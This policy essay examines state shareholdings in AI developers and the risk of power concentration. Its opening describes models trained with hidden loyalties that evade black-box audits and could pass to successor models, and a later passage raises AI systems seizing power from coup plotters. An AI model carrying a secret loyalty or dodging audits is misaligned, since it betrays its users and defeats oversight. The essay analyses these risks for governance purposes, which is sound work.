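A model with a hidden loyalty secretly serves one person or group while appearing to work normally. For such a plan to succeed, someone with access to the training process would have to build in the loyalty, and the developer's staff and outside testers would have to miss it. Armies, ministries or large companies would have to give the model important work. The model would then have to recognise an opportunity and act on it effectively, probably in many places at once. Davidson and colleagues warn that if developers used such a model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

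Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to have a hidden loyalty to a politician and found that outside tests mostly missed it, while checks of the training data found it. No public evidence shows such a loyalty in a frontier model. The nearest real case, a far cruder one, occurred in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed almost at once, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The incident shows that one insider can change a widely used model for political ends, but not that anyone could hide such a change for long.

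An ordinary shareholder does not see training data, so a small state holding would not help anyone plant a hidden loyalty in a model or find one. A director appointed by the state could help with either, by requesting an independent check of the data or by opposing one on the grounds that the data were too sensitive for outsiders. Founders and senior engineers have much easier access to the training process than any official, so the risk of hidden loyalties is as much a reason to oversee founders as to distrust governments.

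### Exclusive access

Exclusive access would matter only if one system were well ahead of anything others could use. A small group would have to decide who used it, keep everyone else from learning enough to object, and turn the system's skill at hacking, weapons design or political strategy into actual control before others caught up. Davidson and colleagues expect that a lead could grow very quickly once AI does most of the research that improves AI. This prediction is speculative, and the whole pathway depends on it.

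Under President Trump's June order, officials can already see some models up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. This early access gives them little advantage while several companies have systems of similar ability, but it would give them a large one if a new generation of models arrived every month.

A merger of the leading developers would remove the protection that competition now provides. A state with 5 per cent of each company could not force a merger. Delaware law usually requires more than half of all votes to approve one, so a state with half the votes could block any merger and would need few other shareholders' votes to approve one. The government's antitrust officials could then decide not to challenge the merger.

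A state-appointed director could also help keep access secret by persuading the board to reserve a dangerous model for the armed forces.

A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that such a coup could also endanger the plotters. They would have to trust AI systems to carry it out and could not easily have people supervise those systems. If the systems had their own goals, the plotters might have made it easy for the AI to take power instead.

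### From a small holding to the whole company

A state's holding can make the steps in these pathways easier through information, appointments, secrecy or mergers.

| Holding | Information | Appointments | Secrecy and mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 5% | Published accounts | None | No influence |
| The only outside vote | Company documents that other investors may not see | None, unless the contract grants them | The founder and the state can agree on a plan without another outside shareholder to object |
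| 50% of the votes | Whatever the state's directors see | Up to the whole board | Can block a merger, and nearly pass one alone |
| Full nationalisation | Everything | All senior posts | Can classify the work and combine developers by order |

A passive 5 per cent makes none of the steps noticeably easier, though it gives officials a financial reason not to restrain the company.

A state that is the only outside investor with votes, as China's AI fund was in DeepSeek's June round, has very little formal power if the founder holds nearly all the other votes. The danger is that the founder and officials could make a secret arrangement that no other investor can discover and challenge. In an ordinary company, a pension fund or a rival investor might learn of such an arrangement and sue, but here every other outsider has given up its vote and most of its access to documents. No evidence shows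 that DeepSeek has made such an arrangement.

A state with half the votes in a company could appoint the people who run it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the senator promised the government "equal representation" on each board. Under his bill, four of the seven commissioners could decide how to cast half the votes at every large American developer, giving them a say in more of the industry than any founder has now. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether a president or a party could make them vote as a group.

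Full nationalisation would remove private shareholders and their lawsuits. It would also let officials put the developer's researchers under security rules that make it a crime to speak to the press. But nationalisation would be a public act. Congress would probably have to pass a law and fund it, and could insist on inspectors and regular hearings. A government that relied on small stakes and private pressure could avoid most of that scrutiny.

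The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* treats "soft" shareholdings and "hard" nationalisation as the same threat. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures like shares, subsidies and security vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun. Small stakes can grow, but governments also give up large ones, as the US Treasury did at General Motors. Treating all forms of holding alike also hides the differences that matter most here, because the form determines which officials can do what.

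### One national project or several

Some people want the government to lead the development of the most advanced AI, whether or not it owns shares in the developers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States to have some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, though not necessarily through formal nationalisation. The leading developers might instead merge more or less voluntarily and work with the government under defence contracts, as Boeing does.

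Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, would be the most powerful weapon ever built, and that private companies cannot protect it from Chinese spies. He expected commercial rivalry to push them to take risks with safety. He also feared that a chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government without employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of a developer's staff by the time superintelligence arrived. He thought only the state has a proven chain of command, with courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. The special structures of AI companies, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He was presumably thinking of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

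The argument about founders is strong, but the argument about the state relies on generals refusing illegal orders, and advanced AI might weaken that check. If AI would let a chief executive do without employees, it would also let a president do without soldiers. Aschenbrenner partly recognised the problem. He noted that Congress and even the vice president had not known about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, and suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's main officials. Confirmation would help at the start, but senators could do little afterwards about work they were not allowed to see.

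The project has not yet appeared. Dubach compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of the technical predictions were doing well but most of the political ones were not. The developers had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project. Officials have intervened more since then, through the June export controls and the September accord, but they have kept the developers separate. Some of the dates Aschenbrenner forecast are still in the future.

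Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined the alternatives more systematically. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The best guess of Forethought, a research institute, was that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it called the piece a rough note and its conclusion very uncertain.

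A single project would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could reduce it too, and rivals also have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and compete on safety. A single project could either reduce or intensify racing with China. If the United States combined its chips in one project, it might gain a lead large enough to let it slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by combining its own chips, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause.

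The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target and might attract attacks earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that a national project built with today's supply chains could contain Chinese components designed for spying or sabotage. Several projects could share that weakness if they bought from the same suppliers, but an attacker who got into the only project would have access to everything.

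Forethought is clearer that a single project would increase the risk of concentrated power. The project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to reveal its abuses, and it would have less need to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president wouldn't have to divide limited attention among several projects. A well-designed project could still have checks and sell its services widely. But officials could later drop these voluntary rules, whereas a company can't choose to have no competitors.

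People who think AI is likely to escape human control will give this argument less weight. If so, each additional project is another chance for someone to build an uncontrollable system, and having a single careful project might be worth the political danger. Forethought put the risk of AI takeover below 10 per cent, lower than many others who worry about it, and acknowledged that a different estimate could change its conclusion.

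It also denied that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If each frontier system costs $100 billion to develop and all such systems together earn $250 billion, two developers can each earn $125 billion and make a profit. The government can also work closely with several companies, as it does with makers of military aircraft.

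Forethought has since studied a project shared by several governments, but most of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is unfinished, and Forethought does not plan to continue it. Sharing control among states would make it harder for any one leader to seize it. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, at the extreme, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Citizens would then have no rival state to flee to or ask for help.

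### Racing between states

Supporters of a national project often argue that China will build superintelligence first if the United States does not hurry. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind this argument and argues that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it before it was finished. A race would also leave less time to learn how to control the system. The few Americans who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China, which would make a coup at home much easier.

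A government could try to avoid an attack by keeping its project secret. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably fail, because such a project needs vast amounts of electricity, chips and staff. China could keep up with the United States if it learned enough to steal the research, and would have more reason to attack if it could not. The attempt at secrecy would also prevent the American public and most of Congress from overseeing the project.

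The paper compares the situation to a game in which each country either holds back or races. Its numbers are invented and represent only how much each country values each outcome. The table applies them to the United States and China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Each country does best if both hold back, but if one races, the other should race too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Suppose the United States believes that China will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p if it holds back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if it races. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, holding back requires only a little trust, which inspections could provide.

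The result depends on the value of winning alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at only 2 because they expect even a victory to end in disaster or the loss of democracy. The leaders who would control the system might value it more highly, since they would gain the power that their citizens lost. If a president valued winning alone at 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did. It would yield 12 rather than 10 if China held back, and 1 rather than 0 if China raced. If China's leader thought the same way, both countries would race and end up with 1 each. Domestic checks on leaders may therefore make an international agreement easier to reach.

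Inspections are the other weak point, because a superintelligence project would be harder to tell apart from civilian AI than Katzke and Futerman believe. In 2026 the companies most likely to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they can use the same kinds of chips and data centres for both. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, which is much harder than counting them.

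A later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, more likely to end in war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to agree on a moratorium. All of these arguments concern a technology that does not exist yet. Governments already treat AI as a contest between nations, but no state is known to have attacked another's data centres to stop a superintelligence.

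State shareholding plays a small part in this, because fear of a hostile superpower would be a much stronger reason to race than any gain on the shares.

### The founders' power

Keeping the state out would still leave founders in charge at SpaceX, Anthropic and DeepSeek, where they control most of the shareholder votes. Americans can vote a president out after four years, and Congress can impeach one sooner, but neither has comparable power over a founder. If AI gives its controllers the abilities Aschenbrenner expects, leaving it under private control means trusting a few people the public did not choose.

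This worry crosses party lines. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. On the right, Steve Bannon's programme War Room has repeatedly attacked the power of a few unelected technologists, Fortune reported. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of state shareholdings overlook their civic benefits.

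Private control is not a safe default. A founder could secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If armies and ministries then used that model, the founder could gain power over the state without winning an election or owning weapons. Public directors with access to safety tests and training records would make that harder.

For now, though, founders are much weaker than governments. They have no soldiers, police or courts, and no founder could do to the Commerce Department what the department's June letter did to Anthropic. Officials can already use force, and what they mainly lack is the founders' technical skill to build and alter frontier models.

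An alliance between the state and an AI company is more dangerous than either alone, because each has what the other needs and stops acting as a check on the other. Musk came close to combining the two roles in early 2025, when he led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort while running xAI. His team gained access to sensitive government databases, though courts restricted some of that access, and he left the post after about four months. The state owned no part of xAI. A gift of shares could strengthen such an alliance by giving both sides an interest in the same share price, but personal ties, contracts and campaign donations can also strengthen it.

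Public ownership reduces the founders' power only if someone independent of the head of government votes the state's shares. If a president can choose and dismiss that person, the shares give the president a new way to pressure the founders without giving the public any additional protection.

### Courts, elections and one-party rule

In a country with independent courts and fair elections, a small state holding is one of the lesser dangers. Judges can review what officials do with it, journalists can report on it, and the next government can sell it. The founders' power has less oversight, because few laws cover what a private company may do with a very capable model before releasing it. A public director could be useful there, since anyone who abused the post would risk exposure.

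State control of a company becomes more dangerous when the government begins to escape these checks. In 2001 Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, took over NTV, the country's leading independent television channel. Gazprom owned nearly half the shares and had guaranteed large loans to NTV's parent company. The channel's founder, Vladimir Gusinsky, had been jailed the year before, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that the authorities had used his detention to press him to sell his media business to Gazprom. Many of NTV's journalists left, and the channel stopped being a serious critic of the Kremlin.

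The NTV case shows that a government can combine shares, debts and prosecutors to take control of a politically important company, although NTV was a broadcaster, not an AI developer, and the state's holding was far larger than 5 per cent. It suggests that a stake acquired under a trustworthy government could become dangerous under a later one. It also shows the limits of relying on founders, because Gusinsky resisted for a time but the state had to overcome only one person's resistance.

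One-party states have less need to own shares in AI developers, because the ruling party can already give companies orders. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the IPO of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days before it was due to start trading and shortly after he criticised them in a speech. Ma later gave up control of Ant. The party would probably also stop a founder in China who tried to use AI against it.

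The more serious danger in such a state is that one leader could use AI to escape the party's control. Senior officials and security chiefs are often the only people who can remove a dictator. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues were able to force him out as Soviet leader because the head of the KGB, the security service, was on their side. Removing him would have been much harder if his guards, surveillance and communications had depended on AI that obeyed only him.

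## Ownership designs that limit state control

The public can profit from AI developers without giving the government of the day power over them, but only if the law separates the public's financial stake from voting rights, access to the companies' confidential information and the power to regulate. Norway and Alaska have tried for years to limit politicians' control over oil revenue, as Britain has with bank shares, with mixed success.

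### Shares without votes

Non-voting shares stop officials from using the public's holding to elect directors or approve a merger, while the public still receives the same dividends as other owners. Officials could get around this with a separate contract that gives them a veto or a place at board meetings. A law that lets the government hold the shares should therefore void any such agreement.

Non-voting shares can also regain votes when they are sold. A government with shares like Anthropic's non-voting Class N could sell them to a friendly buyer, who would then hold a large block of votes. American bank regulators mostly prevent this for big investors in banks, whose shares usually gain votes only in a wide public offering or when each buyer gets less than 2 per cent of a class of the bank's voting shares.

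If the state held an equal stake in every large developer, as OpenAI suggested, it would have no financial motive to favour one of them. But officials would decide which companies count as large, and they could attach a veto to the state's shares in one company but not another.

### Norway's fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil revenue. According to Zuckerman, it manages well over $2 trillion and owns more than 2 per cent of all European shares. A unit of the central bank runs the fund under a written mandate from the finance ministry, and parliament debates important changes to that mandate. The fund may hold no more than 10 per cent of a company's voting shares, and it publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholder meeting. The government may spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value in an average year.

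Two other rules of Norway's sovereign wealth fund matter more for AI. The fund may not invest in Norway, so ministers cannot use it to rescue or reward a company at home. It may buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to list, which keeps the fund out of most private deals with special terms.

An American fund for AI shares could not copy the ban on domestic investment, because the developers are American. It could gradually sell the donated shares and buy a broad portfolio instead. As quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's April paper on a public wealth fund similarly suggests that the fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", including companies that merely use AI. The paper leaves how to fill the fund to later talks between policymakers and AI companies.

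Norwegian politicians have put pressure on their fund too. In August 2025, a month before an election, the press reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that services fighter-jet engines. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, asked for a review, and within days the fund sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies. That November, parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions until a commission could rewrite the rules. Stoltenberg had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

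Politicians changed the fund's behaviour twice in four months, but they acted in public, and the second change required a vote in parliament. An independent fund cannot stop a legislature from changing its mandate, though it can make political interference visible.

### Alaska's fund and fixed terms

The Alaska Permanent Fund has over $89 billion in assets, according to the U.S. Senate summary of the Sanders bill. Alaska's constitution directs at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the fund and forbids the legislature to spend the principal. The governor appoints all six trustees, two from the cabinet and four others to staggered four-year terms.

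Fixed, staggered terms prevent a new leader from replacing every trustee at once, but they offer little protection in Alaska, where the governor can dismiss a trustee by giving a reason in writing. Even where the law forbids dismissal, a president could leave seats empty until too few trustees remained to make decisions. A rule that trustees stay until their successors arrive would reduce that risk. A president could also promise a second term to trustees who cooperate, which limiting trustees to a single term would prevent.

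In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, cut that year's dividend by about half, to $1,022 a person. The state supreme court upheld the cut because the legislature must approve the dividend each year, as it does other spending. In December 2021 the trustees dismissed the fund's director, Angela Rodell. She called the dismissal political retribution for opposing the larger withdrawals that Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, wanted. Investigators hired by the legislature did not find that Dunleavy had ordered it.

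The principal, which Alaska's constitution protects, survived both disputes. Only ordinary law protected the dividend and the director. The payment in the Sanders bill would be as vulnerable as Alaska's dividend, because Congress would have to approve it every year.

Trustees could instead choose their own successors, as the trustees of Anthropic's trust do. A president could then neither appoint nor dismiss them, but voters could not replace trustees who did the job badly.

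### Britain's bank shares

In November 2008 the British Treasury set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI) to manage its shares in the banks it had rescued, chiefly Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds. The government's page *UK Financial Investments Limited* describes UKFI as a company that operates at arm's length from government, with the Treasury as its sole shareholder. It was to manage the shares commercially and leave daily decisions to the banks' boards.

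Ministers and members of parliament bypassed UKFI. In December 2011 the chancellor, George Osborne, told parliament that he wanted RBS to shrink its investment bank. In January 2012 RBS announced deep cuts, and its chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million after the opposition threatened a vote in parliament. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking recommended abolishing UKFI, which it regarded as a fig leaf for direct government control.

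The Treasury kept UKFI for another five years, then moved its staff and mandate to UK Government Investments, another company it owns, in March 2018. A minister who can merge the independent manager into another body can also replace it with a more compliant one.

The successor's rules were nevertheless sensible. UK Government Investments (2021) agreed with the Treasury to tell NatWest (formerly RBS) how it would vote and to disclose its votes afterwards. It also promised to make decisions about each company separately rather than for its portfolio as a whole. A fund with shares in several AI developers could make the same promise to reduce the harm from common ownership, though outsiders would struggle to check whether the fund kept it. The agreement was not legally binding, and the Treasury could change it at any time.

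The rules did not protect Alison Rose, NatWest's next chief executive. In July 2023 she admitted that she had discussed the politician Nigel Farage's account with a BBC journalist. The board declared its full confidence in her, but she resigned within hours, after the Treasury and the prime minister's office raised concerns. Rose had made a serious mistake, and the board might have changed its mind anyway. But the government, which then owned about 39 per cent of the bank, was able to apply pressure without voting its shares. A law could expose this kind of pressure by requiring ministers to publish every contact with a company that the state partly owns.

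### Contracts, secrets and sale dates

Requiring the parties to publish the contract would reveal hidden vetoes, discounts and promises of favours. It would show, for example, whether China's AI fund may nominate a DeepSeek director. The parties could avoid disclosure by leaving some terms unwritten. A rule that courts will not enforce unpublished terms would limit secret vetoes more than secret favours, because an official who grants export licences can keep a promise without a court.

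Officials who see a developer's accounts or test results could pass them to a rival, trade on them or keep them within a small group. UK Government Investments addressed part of this problem by normally relying on published information, as other large investors do, and by adopting rules against insider dealing. Its staff could still receive confidential information when their work required it. At an AI developer, an official could also get around a restriction to published information by learning confidential information in another role, such as testing models before release.

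A fixed date for selling the shares prevents the next government from using a stake acquired by its predecessor. But the legislature can postpone the date, and the government can sell to an ally or buy new shares later. A single deadline would also lower the price, since every buyer would know that the state had to sell. If the government instead sold a $62.5 billion stake in OpenAI evenly over ten years, it would sell about $6 billion a year, which a large listed company's shareholders could absorb.

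A government that owns AI shares could limit political control over their sale as Britain did with its later sales of NatWest shares. The Treasury had to approve any sale, so politicians controlled the timing. From 2021, however, it let the investment bank Morgan Stanley sell shares gradually within limits fixed in advance, and ministers could no longer choose each day's sales. The government sold its last shares in May 2025. Under a similar plan for AI shares, the public would miss some of the later gains if the developers kept growing.

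### Owners and regulators

An official who can stop a model's release should not also manage shares that gain value when the model sells. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the wide release of GPT-5.6. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reported that the company made the changes before it got permission to proceed. Lutnick and Bessent had also been considering where the government might put donated AI shares. Nobody has shown that one discussion affected the other, but an outsider could not tell if it had.

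Congress could give the shares to a body with no part in testing, licensing or procurement, and bar its staff from moving directly into jobs in those areas. A president who can give orders to both that body and the agencies doing this work could still undermine the separation. Britain's agreement did not fully separate ownership from regulation either, because the Treasury owned the NatWest shares and also coordinated the regulators' actions concerning the bank.

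Axios suggested that Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum on AI standards might let the government invest while playing a less dominant role in regulation. Standards that several countries had agreed on would be harder to adjust in one company's favor. But American officials would still have to enforce them at home, and could be more lenient with companies in which the government owned shares.

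### Money without shares

A tax is the simplest way for the government to collect money from companies without getting shareholder votes. The American corporate tax already takes 21 per cent of taxable profits, so the government has something like a large non-voting stake in every profitable company. The tax needs no valuation, fund or trustees, and every company pays the same rate. However, Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

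A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, would raise money even from developers that are losing money. It would also make AI more expensive for users, and a business could try to avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on its own machines. Bill Gates suggested in 2017 that companies pay tax on robots much as workers pay income tax, partly to slow automation. Officials would have to decide what counts as a robot, which is even harder when software replaces the worker.

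Warrants, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a set price, would let the public share in a rise in value, and they carry no vote until the holder uses them to buy shares. In October 2008 the US Treasury put $10 billion into Goldman Sachs and received shares and warrants. Goldman repaid the money in 2009 and bought back the warrants for $1.1 billion, so taxpayers profited without the government ever becoming a voting shareholder.

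Suppose the government held warrants to buy 5 per cent of OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion. Ignoring dilution, exercising them at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would gain the government $19.9 billion, compared with $62.5 billion from donated shares. At $800 billion, the shares would be worth $40 billion and the warrants nothing, unless the valuation later rose above $852 billion. The contract could require OpenAI to pay the gain in cash, so that the government never received a vote.

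A safety drawback of warrants is that they would give a government more financial reason than an ordinary shareholder has to tolerate a risky strategy. A warrant holder gains from every rise in the share price above the set price but loses nothing more if the shares fall below that price.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020 as a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of any profits that are very large compared with the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

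World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. A company with profits of $200 billion, more than any company had earned in a single year by the time O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, would pay only $0.8 billion. With profits of $2 trillion, it would pay about $171 billion. A company might agree to this today because it would probably never have to pay. The money could go to people in every country, not just the company's home country.

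The same company would have a strong reason to escape the promise once the payments became large. It could keep reported profits low by spending more on computing power, or persuade whoever could enforce the promise to change it. OpenAI's history gives some grounds for this worry. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the non-profit's claim to those excess returns with a stake in the company. A Windfall Clause would need an outside party, such as a court-supervised trust, with the right and the money to sue to enforce it.

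### Stopping a dangerous model without votes

Taxes, warrants and non-voting shares would leave the public unable to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Sanders wants the public to have voting rights for this reason. His concern is reasonable, since money paid out after a disaster would not undo it.

A narrow safety veto could solve much of this problem. The government would hold a golden share that let it delay a model only if the model had failed a published test, such as one for helping people make biological weapons. Technical specialists, rather than a minister, would decide and would have to give written reasons. The delay would end after, say, 90 days unless a court extended it. The veto should also cover delivery to the armed forces, because otherwise officials could use a model themselves while denying it to everyone else.

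Even a narrow veto invites bargaining, as the US Steel case showed. To avoid a long safety review, an AI developer might change how its chatbot discusses the president. Officials could also stretch the meaning of "safety", as the Pentagon did with "supply chain risk" when it blacklisted Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear whether officials would seek a golden share in an AI developer.

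Legislation is the better option if the legislature is willing to act. Congress could require every frontier developer to share its test results and meet the same standard, whether or not the state owned part of it. Companies could challenge decisions in court, and officials would have no shares to protect. A law can become outdated quickly, and a rule that covers only public releases would miss a dangerous model used internally. But if Congress passes an act to let the government keep shares in OpenAI, it could include safety rules in the same act.

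Shareholder votes are a poor way for a government to oversee AI safety. A government with a 5 per cent holding cannot stop a release, and one with half the votes would have power over hiring, prices and political content as well as safety.

### Five questions for any deal

Readers can judge most of a new deal by asking who votes the shares, who appoints those voters, who sees inside information, who can sell the shares, and who can review what these people do. The safest deals keep the head of government out of the first four roles and give courts and the public a real part in the review. The table applies these questions to three cases.

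| Question | DeepSeek's state fund | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes? | The AI fund, with about 0.39% of the votes; who instructs it is unknown | Unknown | An independent commission, with half the votes |
| Who appoints? | Unknown for the fund's voting decisions; no reported DeepSeek director | Unknown | The president, from lists by congressional leaders, with Senate consent |
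| Who sees inside information? | The fund, through a shareholder's legal rights; any further rights are unknown | Unknown | The state's directors; limits on passing it to officials are unclear |
| Who can sell? | The fund, though a listing could delay sales | Unknown | The commission, if the bill allows sales, which is disputed |
| Who can review? | Unknown; a prospectus would reveal some terms | Unknown; Congress, if it has to approve the gift | The public sees the votes each quarter; shareholders have little right to sue |

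DeepSeek's state fund has so few votes that most of the unknown answers would matter only if its unpublished contract gave it special rights.

Nobody can yet judge OpenAI's offer. The parties would have to settle which votes the shares carry, who runs the fund and whether the foundation's control of OpenAI needs renegotiating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Even the 5 per cent is uncertain, because Altman said in July that reports of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies". To show that it is not buying influence, OpenAI could publish a draft contract with non-voting shares and a sale schedule before it goes public.

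Sanders has publicly answered far more of the questions, and his summary adds a useful rule against using the fund's money to bail out AI companies. But his fund would have the most power of the three and the weakest shareholder review. The American Action Forum pointed out that the bill protects even private directors from lawsuits when they side with the state's representatives. Removing that protection would give shareholders a way to challenge abuse. Congress would also have to give some appointments to someone else to keep one president from gradually choosing the whole commission.
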